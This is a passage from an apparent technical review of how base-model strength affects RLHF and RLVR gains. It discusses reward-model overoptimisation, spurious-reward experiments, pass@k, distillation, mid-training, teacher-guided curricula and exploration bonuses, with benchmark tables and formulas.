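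The gain is an average over three reasoning benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and LiveCodeBench (programming). It doesn't measure how much people liked the responses. The training also mixed RLHF with RLVR. The reward model learned from preference-ranked pairs of responses for general chat, and from right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and code.

The table gives scores for the 9-billion-parameter policy before and after training, with four samples per prompt. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects.

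| Benchmark | After SFT | PPO with 9B reward model | PPO with 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |

Even the largest gains were small compared with the differences that pretraining and SFT had already produced. Knowledge, as measured by MMLU, didn't improve. Hou and colleagues note that MMLU scores depend heavily on pretraining. With 16 samples per prompt, PPO with the larger reward model lowered the score further, to 69.4. That looks like an alignment tax, but the loss depended on the algorithm. GRPO with the same reward model left MMLU at its starting score of 71.4.

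The larger policy may have gained less because it had fewer mistakes left to correct, so its smaller gain doesn't mean it ended up worse. The 9-billion-parameter policy started with an average of about 32% on the three reasoning benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion-parameter policy's gain of 1.9 points would have removed the same share if it had started at about 71%. If it started lower than that, RLHF removed a smaller share of its errors than it did for the smaller policy.

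Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit the gains from training. A reward model with 32 billion parameters may have trouble recognising the better of two responses from a policy six times its size. The size difference can't be the whole explanation, because larger policies also gained less with a reward model of 200 billion parameters. The choice of tasks may matter too. On AlignBench, a benchmark of general chat, policies did better with the smaller reward model, perhaps because the larger one had learned the noise in people's preferences.

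Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) provide a more recent comparison in *Nemotron-Cascade*, though over a much narrower range of sizes. They trained Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters using SFT on long reasoning, then RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and no KL penalty. The RLHF prompts excluded mathematics and competitive programming. The scores below are from just before and just after RLHF. ArenaHard tests responses to difficult user requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software.

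| Benchmark | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 71.7 → 89.9 | 73.9 → 93.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 → 67.3 | 63.1 → 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 → 33.3 | 34.5 → 38.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.3 → 67.3 | 68.3 → 71.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 → 75.1 | 81.1 → 81.8 |

The larger policy finished ahead on all of these tests. It gained slightly more than the smaller one on ArenaHard, the test closest to what the reward model measured, and less on mathematics, where it had started almost ten points ahead. So the decline that Hou and colleagues found does not occur in all preference training. It may be specific to reasoning scores, or appear only across a wider range of model sizes.

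The gains in programming are surprising because RLHF used no competitive-programming prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute them mainly to shorter and less repetitive reasoning. Training limited each response to 12,000 tokens, and the reward model gave low scores to responses that reached the limit before finishing. A model that stops repeating itself completes more of its solutions, which helps users, but the benefit depends on the model already being able to find those solutions.

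Both policies also gained 0.3 points on MMLU, so there was no alignment tax on this benchmark even at 8 billion parameters. A small model from 2025 can be much stronger than one of similar size from 2022 because its developers trained it on more and better text. Parameter counts from different years are therefore poor evidence of where the tax begins.

These findings fit a pattern in which the gain from training first rises with the strength of the starting model and then falls. A weak model produces too few good responses for training to reinforce, while a strong one has few bad responses left to suppress. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward also rises and then falls, peaking at a success rate of one half. Askell and colleagues may have observed the rising part of the curve and Hou and colleagues the falling part. But the two studies used different interventions and different tests, so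 the curve is a plausible interpretation rather than a measured result.

### How far a policy can move before the reward misleads it

A weak policy can't keep catching up indefinitely through longer RLHF training, because the reward model becomes unreliable once the policy has moved far enough from where it started.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured that distance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then trained policies on a proxy's scores and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy's score kept rising, which is called overoptimisation.

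For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.5, for example, the peak would come at a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats, and by about 55 nats the policy would be no better than when it started.

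Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy scored better overall but improved less, as in the later work on GLM models. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the researchers had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The results were similar with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

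This matters for a weak base model because training has to change it more. Raising a good response to a probability of one half takes at least 2.8 nats of KL divergence if it starts at one in a thousand, and 9.7 if it starts at one in a billion. With the invented constants above, the reward would still be a useful guide in the first case. In the second, the gold score would start to fall before the good response became common, even if that response was sampled during training.

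In real runs, some of the KL divergence also comes from changes unrelated to the good response. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve a similar improvement. The calculation is therefore optimistic for weak models. On the other hand, the experiment used simulated raters and covered only two policies, both fine-tuned with SFT on the InstructGPT demonstrations. A developer can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, which extends the range over which the reward model is accurate.

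### Reinforcement learning on a half-trained model

Models of different sizes or from different developers differ in many ways at once. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model and saving copies along the way, so that the early copies were weaker versions of the same base model. They gave each copy the same post-training on mathematics problems, using RLVR alone, SFT alone or SFT followed by RLVR.

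After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR raised the model's pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. A common rule of thumb recommends roughly 20 billion tokens for a model of this size. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RLVR alone gave a higher pass@1 than SFT with one worked solution per problem, and about the same as SFT followed by RLVR.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the base model needs much less pretraining than researchers commonly assume. However, their pretraining text was unusually suitable. About 20% of it was high-quality mathematics, or some 800 million tokens by the 4-billion-token copy. Some of the improvement may also be better formatting. An early copy couldn't reliably follow the question-and-answer format, so the researchers gave it eight worked examples in the prompt, whereas the trained versions had learned the format and needed none. The published figures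 for the earliest copies come from runs that worked, but for copies pretrained on 4 to 10 billion tokens, some runs with the same settings and a different random seed failed to improve.

The base model's weakness was clearer on harder problems. On MATH, RLVR alone still helped, but it never matched SFT followed by RLVR, even after all 50 billion tokens of pretraining. The researchers tried to strengthen the base model by pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text and, separately, another 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics.

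The larger model scored higher on MATH both before and after RLVR, but it gained no more from RLVR than the original model did. The model trained on extra mathematical text gained substantially more, and RLVR alone now matched SFT with one solution per problem. This suggests that the original model was weak at this skill mainly because it had seen too little relevant text.

Across the copies, models with a higher pass@k before RLVR also had a higher pass@k afterwards. Pass@k is therefore a low-compute test of whether a training run is worth starting. However, this relationship is with final scores, not improvement, and a strong starting model would probably score well afterwards even if RLVR added nothing.

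The experiment also bears on whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model. RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a copy of the base model. When SFT came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32 considerably, and RLVR then lowered it slightly while pass@1 continued to rise. Bansal and colleagues infer that sharpening comes from doing SFT first. They argue that a model that has already learned from worked solutions to the same problems has few new approaches left to discover.

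Thirty-two attempts are too few to settle this for such a weak model. If it solved every problem 2% of the time, its pass@32 would be only 48%, although it could solve all of them given a few hundred attempts. Raising its success rate to 18% on every problem would lift pass@32 to almost 100% without enabling it to solve any new problems. Real success rates vary between problems, but the same reasoning applies. Yue and colleagues also found sharpening in models trained directly from base models, so SFT can't be the only cause.

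### Two models of the same size

If relevant text matters more than size, two models of the same size from different developers should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* by giving Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Qwen improved far more than Llama.

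To find the cause, the researchers compared how the two models reasoned before training. Qwen already checked its results and backed out of approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. When they trained Llama on examples of these habits and then gave it the same reinforcement learning, it matched or exceeded Qwen. The examples helped even when their final answers were wrong, so Llama had lacked a way of searching for solutions, rather than the solutions themselves. This is an unusually clear case of a base model that was large enough and good enough at arithmetic, but showed these habits too rarely for the reward to reinforce them.

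### When random rewards seem to work

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially on mathematics even when its rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. It also wrote more of its reasoning as code during training. Other model families, including OLMo2, did not respond the same way. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the base model must already have had the abilities that the training brought out.

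To find out when this happens, Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. They trained each model on either a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts or a broad set of 10,000 prompts. Qwen's broad set came from real conversations with chatbots.

Qwen's scores on two mathematics benchmarks rose with the narrow set, but with the broad set, one barely improved and the other fell. OLMo 3 had no such gains. After SFT, it could solve 86% of GSM8K problems, but 400 steps of random rewards on the narrow set cut this to about 32%. Its MMLU score fell only from about 65% to 62%, and its score for following checkable instructions from about 79% to 77%. With the broad set, the model's entropy jumped at around step 400 and its scores collapsed on all three tests. Versions of OLMo 3 with more post-training took longer to degrade.

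Clay and colleagues' explanation is that a model samples its likely responses most often, so a random reward reinforces them most often. On a narrow set of prompts, this makes the model's usual answers even more common. Qwen's usual answers to mathematics problems are often right, so its score rises.

That account is incomplete because a likely response also receives below-average rewards more often, and these push its probability down. The two effects cancel on average, since a reward that doesn't depend on the response gives an expected policy gradient of zero. Any consistent drift must come from the noise in individual updates or from details of the algorithm. One possible source is the cap that PPO and GRPO place on each update. If the cap is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the update stops pushing it, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1.

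The OLMo result also fits the explanation poorly. If training merely made usual answers more common, a model that was right 86% of the time should have kept most of its score. Its score might still have fallen if it usually failed the 100 training problems, which were not in the test. The experiment also does not show that the narrow subject was responsible, because the narrow set had a hundredth as many prompts and the model practised on each one far more often.

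Whatever the mechanism, a rise in Qwen's mathematics scores is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. Many experiments on the limits of RLVR have used Qwen models, including most of those by Yue and colleagues. A control run with random rewards, or a second model family, would make such results easier to interpret. Similarly, in RLHF, if a strong base model improves after training with a poor reward model, the human preferences may have contributed little to the improvement.

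### How the runs fail

Sometimes the policy never receives a useful reward, as with the 8-billion-parameter model that never produced Clay and colleagues' target quotation. Drawing more samples per prompt makes a reward more likely, but Bansal and colleagues found that it may not be the best use of computing power. They collected problems that a 1-billion-parameter model solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts, and trained on them with either 5 or 64 samples per problem. Both runs ended with similar scores, but the run with 5 samples needed much less computation.

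This is consistent with the rule that rarer successes take more samples to find. If a model solves each problem once in 64 attempts, 64 samples contain one success on average, whether the developer uses them all on one problem or spreads them over thirteen. Spreading them trains the policy on a wider variety of problems. Neither choice helps if the success rate is zero on every problem.

A policy can also learn the format of an answer while barely improving at solving the problems. Bansal and colleagues gave a small reward of 0.1 for the right format, on top of the reward for a correct answer. In one of the failed runs on the copy pretrained on 4 billion tokens, the reward on held-out problems plateaued at 0.1. The policy's pass@1 hardly improved, and its pass@32 fell. Its reward on the training problems looked almost the same as in a successful run, so a developer who watched only that curve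 would have missed the failure. By 10 billion tokens of pretraining, results no longer varied this way between seeds.

Longer responses can also give a false impression of progress. Hou and colleagues found that GRPO made responses much longer than PPO did and moved the policy further from the SFT model, yet the two algorithms produced similar scores. Reward was also a poor guide to progress, since it rose steadily throughout training while scores on mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then barely changed.

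Other runs become unstable, often because of the reward model. Wang and colleagues report that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data could make RLHF collapse. Leaving mathematics prompts in the training set lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2 points, because the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably. They also trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that the smaller ones' scores depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality. These problems arose with fairly strong policies, and a weak policy is likely to be more vulnerable because errors in the reward model matter more when correct answers are rare.

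Training can succeed at its own objective and still weaken other abilities. After RLHF, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.8 points lower on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey precise instructions such as a word limit. The reward model gave higher scores to responses that people would like, and these didn't always follow such instructions. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which used a program to check whether responses followed the instructions, raised the score from 45.5 to 83.3. The developers could reverse the loss, but they had to notice it and train specifically to fix it.

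SFT may account for part of the alignment tax. On six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics, Bansal and colleagues found that SFT lowered average scores by 4 to 8 points, while RLVR applied directly to the base model left them almost unchanged. They trained only on mathematics, with a checker and a weak KL penalty, so preference training might have different effects. To find out which stage harms a weak model, a developer would need to run the same benchmarks before SFT, after SFT and after RLHF.

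## What can developers do when the base model lacks the behaviour?

Developers can train the model on examples of the missing behaviour, or they can widen the search for it during reinforcement learning. Training on examples is more reliable because a teacher or dataset provides responses that the base model would almost never sample, but the result depends on the quality of that teacher or dataset. A wider search needs no teacher but still relies on what the base model has learned, and in one comparison the weakest models either did not improve or got worse.

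### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, or SFT on the responses of a stronger "teacher" model, avoids the problem of rare responses because next-token training raises the scores of the teacher's tokens fastest when the model being trained gives them low probability. If that model gives the teacher's token probability p, training raises the token's score at a rate of 1 − p. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the score of the only correct token rises at an average rate of p(1 − p). When p is 0.001, the first rate is a thousand times the second.

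When DeepSeek-AI compared the two methods on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, the copy fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses outperformed the copy trained with large-scale RLVR. This fits the finding of Yue and colleagues that distillation, unlike RLVR, let a model solve more problems than its base model at every k. But the comparison leaves out the resources used to train R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning on a much larger base model. Distillation therefore gave the smaller model some of the benefit of the larger model's pretraining.

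Developers can teach the base model the missing behaviour by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's outputs or on human demonstrations. This is one reason RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With either source, the model may copy its teacher's mistakes. Developers of the most capable models also have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

### Why the best SFT score can mislead

More demonstrations don't always make a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Qu cites experiments by Kang and colleagues (2025) in which models that scored higher after SFT sometimes scored lower than the others after identical reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k and the loss on held-out examples predicted the final results much better than SFT accuracy did.

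A model with lower pass@1 can be the better starting point for reinforcement learning. Suppose model A always solves half of the training problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 30% of the time. A has the higher pass@1, but its pass@64 is also 50%, while B's is almost 100%. GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same problem, and A's responses to a given problem all earn the same reward. With eight responses per problem, 94% of B's groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise B's pass@1 to nearly 100% while leaving A's at 50%.

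SFT can push a model towards A's condition if it trains the model on the same few solutions until it memorises them. Memorising lowers the loss on the training examples but tends to raise it on new ones, which may be why held-out loss is a useful warning. Developers choosing between SFT models should therefore compare their pass@k on the problems they plan to use for reinforcement learning. Pass@k can't be computed for most RLHF prompts, because they have no correct answer, but the reward variance that Razin and colleagues measured could serve a similar purpose.

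### Mid-training

Developers can supply the behaviour through mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on selected data before post-training begins. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested whether it is better to use a fixed amount of computing power for mid-training or for reinforcement learning. They used the small models from their experiments on expansion, and focused both kinds of training on arithmetic problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve.

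To compare the costs, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

T = (5/3) · N · r · L

Here N is the number of prompts, r is the number of responses to each prompt, and L is the length of each response in tokens. The factor of 5/3 is there because reinforcement learning has to generate each response and run it through the reference model, as well as train on it. With six responses of 2,048 tokens, one prompt takes as much compute as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

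The best way to split the budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@1 was highest with 80% for mid-training and 20% for reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage included, 20% for mid-training and 80% for reinforcement learning did best. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems. By the formula above, the main experiment gave reinforcement learning about twice the budget of mid-training, but the results were similar when Zhang, Neubig and Yue repeated the comparison with equal budgets.

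With budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training therefore seems to replace some of the search that a large enough reinforcement learning run can do without it. This applies only to a model that sometimes succeeds, as the tested model did on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

During mid-training, the model also learned from complete worked solutions, which a program wrote at almost no cost in this experiment. For most real tasks, a developer would have to find solutions, pay people to write them or generate them with a stronger model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also used a fifth of the mid-training budget on easier problems so that the model wouldn't forget how to solve them.

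The extra data can sometimes be very simple. In a variation on the experiment with zoo and school problems, the simplest school problems again made up 1% of the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning brought little improvement on school problems when they made up 1% or less of its training prompts. When they made up about 10%, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points. So a developer may not need examples of the full behaviour if the model has learned something similar elsewhere and reinforcement learning includes enough practice in the new setting.

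### Teacher guidance where the model fails

Full distillation can take a very large set of teacher responses, and it may make a model forget other skills. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, propose using a teacher only for problems at the limit of the model's ability. Their method, a form of RLVR, repeats three steps:

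1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, with three different random seeds. The number of attempts before the first success determines the problem's difficulty level.
2. A teacher writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems. Some are problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and the others are problems that it doesn't solve in 256. The developer fine-tunes the model on these solutions.
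3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of difficulty that includes hard problems but also enough solvable ones to produce rewards.

A few solutions can make a difference because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If a problem's success rate is p, a group of G responses is mixed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight responses, raising each response's chance of success from 0.1% to 5% increases the chance of at least one success from 0.8% to 34%. The teacher therefore only has to make the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to take over, even if the model is still unreliable.

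Cai and colleagues ran three rounds on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the five models' average score on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Measure | Starting model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | pass@1 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| AIME 2024 | pass@256 | 36.0% | 32.7% | 48.4% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@256 | 24.4% | 28.0% | 35.8% |
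| MATH500 | pass@1 | 22.4% | 32.5% | 41.4% |
| MATH500 | pass@256 | 86.6% | 84.8% | 92.1% |

Across the three benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The contrast was greatest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, where pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% with ordinary RLVR but rose to 88.0% with the curriculum. For Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary RLVR produced higher scores than the curriculum on AIME 2025 and MATH500, at both k = 1 and k = 256.

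The pass@1 figures are less certain than the others. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 after the curriculum, the paper's main results list 63.9%, but its appendix lists 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two. Either figure is well above the 24.0% from ordinary RLVR.

The low starting scores raise a more serious doubt about the improvement. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. The reasoning model may have scored low because a limit on response length cut off its answers. If so, some of the improvement may come from learning to finish sooner rather than learning new mathematics.

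Cai and colleagues also compared the curriculum only with the starting models and ordinary RLVR. To find out how much the teacher contributed, they would need to run the curriculum without teacher solutions and test SFT on those solutions alone.

The method needs few teacher solutions but a lot of sampling. The training set had about 1,950 problems, so finding the difficult ones could take up to 1.5 million attempts per round. Ordinary training may also work on a problem that the model fails 256 times, since the model's true success rate on it could still be as high as 1.2%.

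### Exploration bonuses for preference training

A developer without a teacher can reward the policy for trying responses it would otherwise be unlikely to produce. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to learning from human preferences. Its algorithm, XPO, builds on online DPO, which collects new comparisons in each round.

Xie and colleagues first prove that online DPO can miss a good response even when there are only two to choose from. If the reference model gives the better one a low enough probability, then with a fixed positive probability online DPO fails to get close to the best policy within

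½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The result applies only when β is below about 0.087, so it doesn't cover the default of 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues used.

For each prompt, XPO samples one response from the current policy and another from the reference model. It then minimises

DPO loss + α · Σ log π(ỹ)

where the sum covers the reference model's responses ỹ, and α controls the strength of the exploration. The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already gives, so some of the probability moves to responses that nobody has compared yet. If people like these new responses, the DPO loss reinforces them. If people don't, the comparisons teach the policy to avoid them.

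Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on coverability, which measures how well the best possible set of samples could represent the policies that training might produce. Coverage depends instead on the reference model's own samples. If there are only two possible responses, coverability is at most 2, no matter how rarely the reference model gives the better one, but it can reach a million if there are a million unrelated responses and any of them might be the best. In theory, XPO can therefore remove the dependence on the starting probabilities, but it can't avoid a long search if trying one response reveals nothing about the others. The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network.

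In the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model went through three rounds of training, with another model used in place of human judges. The first two columns show results on chat benchmarks.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

XPO leads by 2.0 and 2.3 points on the chat benchmarks. Xie and colleagues warn that scores can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs, so the lead may be due to chance. Most of the improvement over SFT came from ordinary DPO. The benchmarks also don't show whether XPO found any kind of response that DPO had missed.

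### Rewarding unfamiliar responses

XPO steers the policy away from the reference model's usual responses but doesn't measure how much two responses differ. Two answers can use different words for the same idea, or similar words for quite different ones. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare responses using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its last internal layer produces as it reads a text. They average these over all the tokens to get one list, h, for each response. Its novelty is

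hᵀ M⁻¹ h, with M = λI + Σ h_j h_jᵀ

where the sum covers the responses already chosen, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The score is high when h points in a direction that earlier responses have not covered. For example, suppose each list has only two numbers, λ is 1 and the first response is (3, 0). Another response at (3, 0) then scores 0.9, while one at (0, 3) scores 9.

Tuyls and colleagues first used this score without any training. The model generated a large pool of responses, and the program sent the most varied ones to an answer checker. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking over 50% more efficient than random selection on four of the five benchmarks. The method could help when each judgement is expensive, as with human raters, but it doesn't save computing power because the model still has to generate the whole pool.

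Weaker models gained least from the method. The strongest models almost always improved, but the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, did no better than with random selection, or did worse. Tuyls and colleagues had expected this because a weak model may have poor internal representations. They also suspect that incoherent text can look novel, which would explain why the method didn't help with responses sampled at a high temperature.

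For reinforcement learning, they added the novelty score to GRPO's reward for correct answers, comparing each response only with others to the same prompt. Responses to a prompt then receive different rewards even when all of them are wrong, so training still updates the policy. But the bonus encourages variety, and the policy can learn which new responses are correct only from the answer checker.

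The training experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the model trained with ordinary GRPO did in 256. Ordinary GRPO did worse than the starting model with many attempts, whereas the bonus preserved or improved the starting model's results. The bonus-trained model's responses were also less likely under the starting model, which suggests that training did more than sharpen it. Still, the clearest benefit was keeping solutions the model would otherwise have lost, and Tuyls and colleagues didn't test training on a weak model.

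### Choosing which responses people compare

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for ways to get more from each human judgement. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had already been through SFT. They simulated the human raters with a reward model, which was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices.

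In ordinary offline RLHF, the starting model writes all the responses for comparison before training begins. Asghari and colleagues instead updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. Their reward model had several output networks so that it could estimate how uncertain its scores were. The algorithm used this estimate to choose which responses to send for comparison, because comparisons with uncertain results can correct the reward model more than predictable ones can.

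The full algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that one million comparisons would match a billion under the offline method, but they did not test this. Exploration alone doesn't explain the tenfold saving, because the algorithm also made frequent updates and added a small positive number to each training signal. The added number prevented a collapse they had seen in earlier online methods.

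The study doesn't show that the algorithm can find behaviour that the starting model lacks. The policy could choose only from its five most likely tokens at each step when it generated responses for comparison. Like a vocabulary mask, this excluded less likely tokens unless training on other responses made them likely enough to enter the top five. The same simulated rater also judged the final results, so the experiment measured how well the policy learned that rater's preferences. The algorithm reduced the number of human judgements needed, which is a separate problem from a weak base model's lack of good responses.

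### Matching the remedy to what is missing

Qu suggests testing the base model before choosing a remedy. If the model has every skill but rarely combines them, Qu recommends a curriculum, rewards for intermediate steps or examples that combine the skills. If a skill is missing or unreliable, mid-training, SFT or distillation should come before or alongside reinforcement learning.

The base model still matters with all of these remedies. Distillation and teacher-guided curricula shift much of the dependence on it to a teacher, mid-training shifts it to a dataset, and process rewards shift it to whoever can specify the right steps. This shift is often worthwhile for RLHF, because people can write good answers to many everyday requests, and SFT on those answers is simpler than searching for them.

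Dependence on the base model is hardest to overcome when no person or model can yet produce the desired response. Developers could then try an exploration bonus, if they have a reward that detects success and a base model that can generate sensible alternatives. Human preferences are a doubtful guide here because raters may not recognise a good answer they couldn't have written. Proof checkers and program tests don't have this limitation, so exploration is more promising for RLVR than for RLHF.
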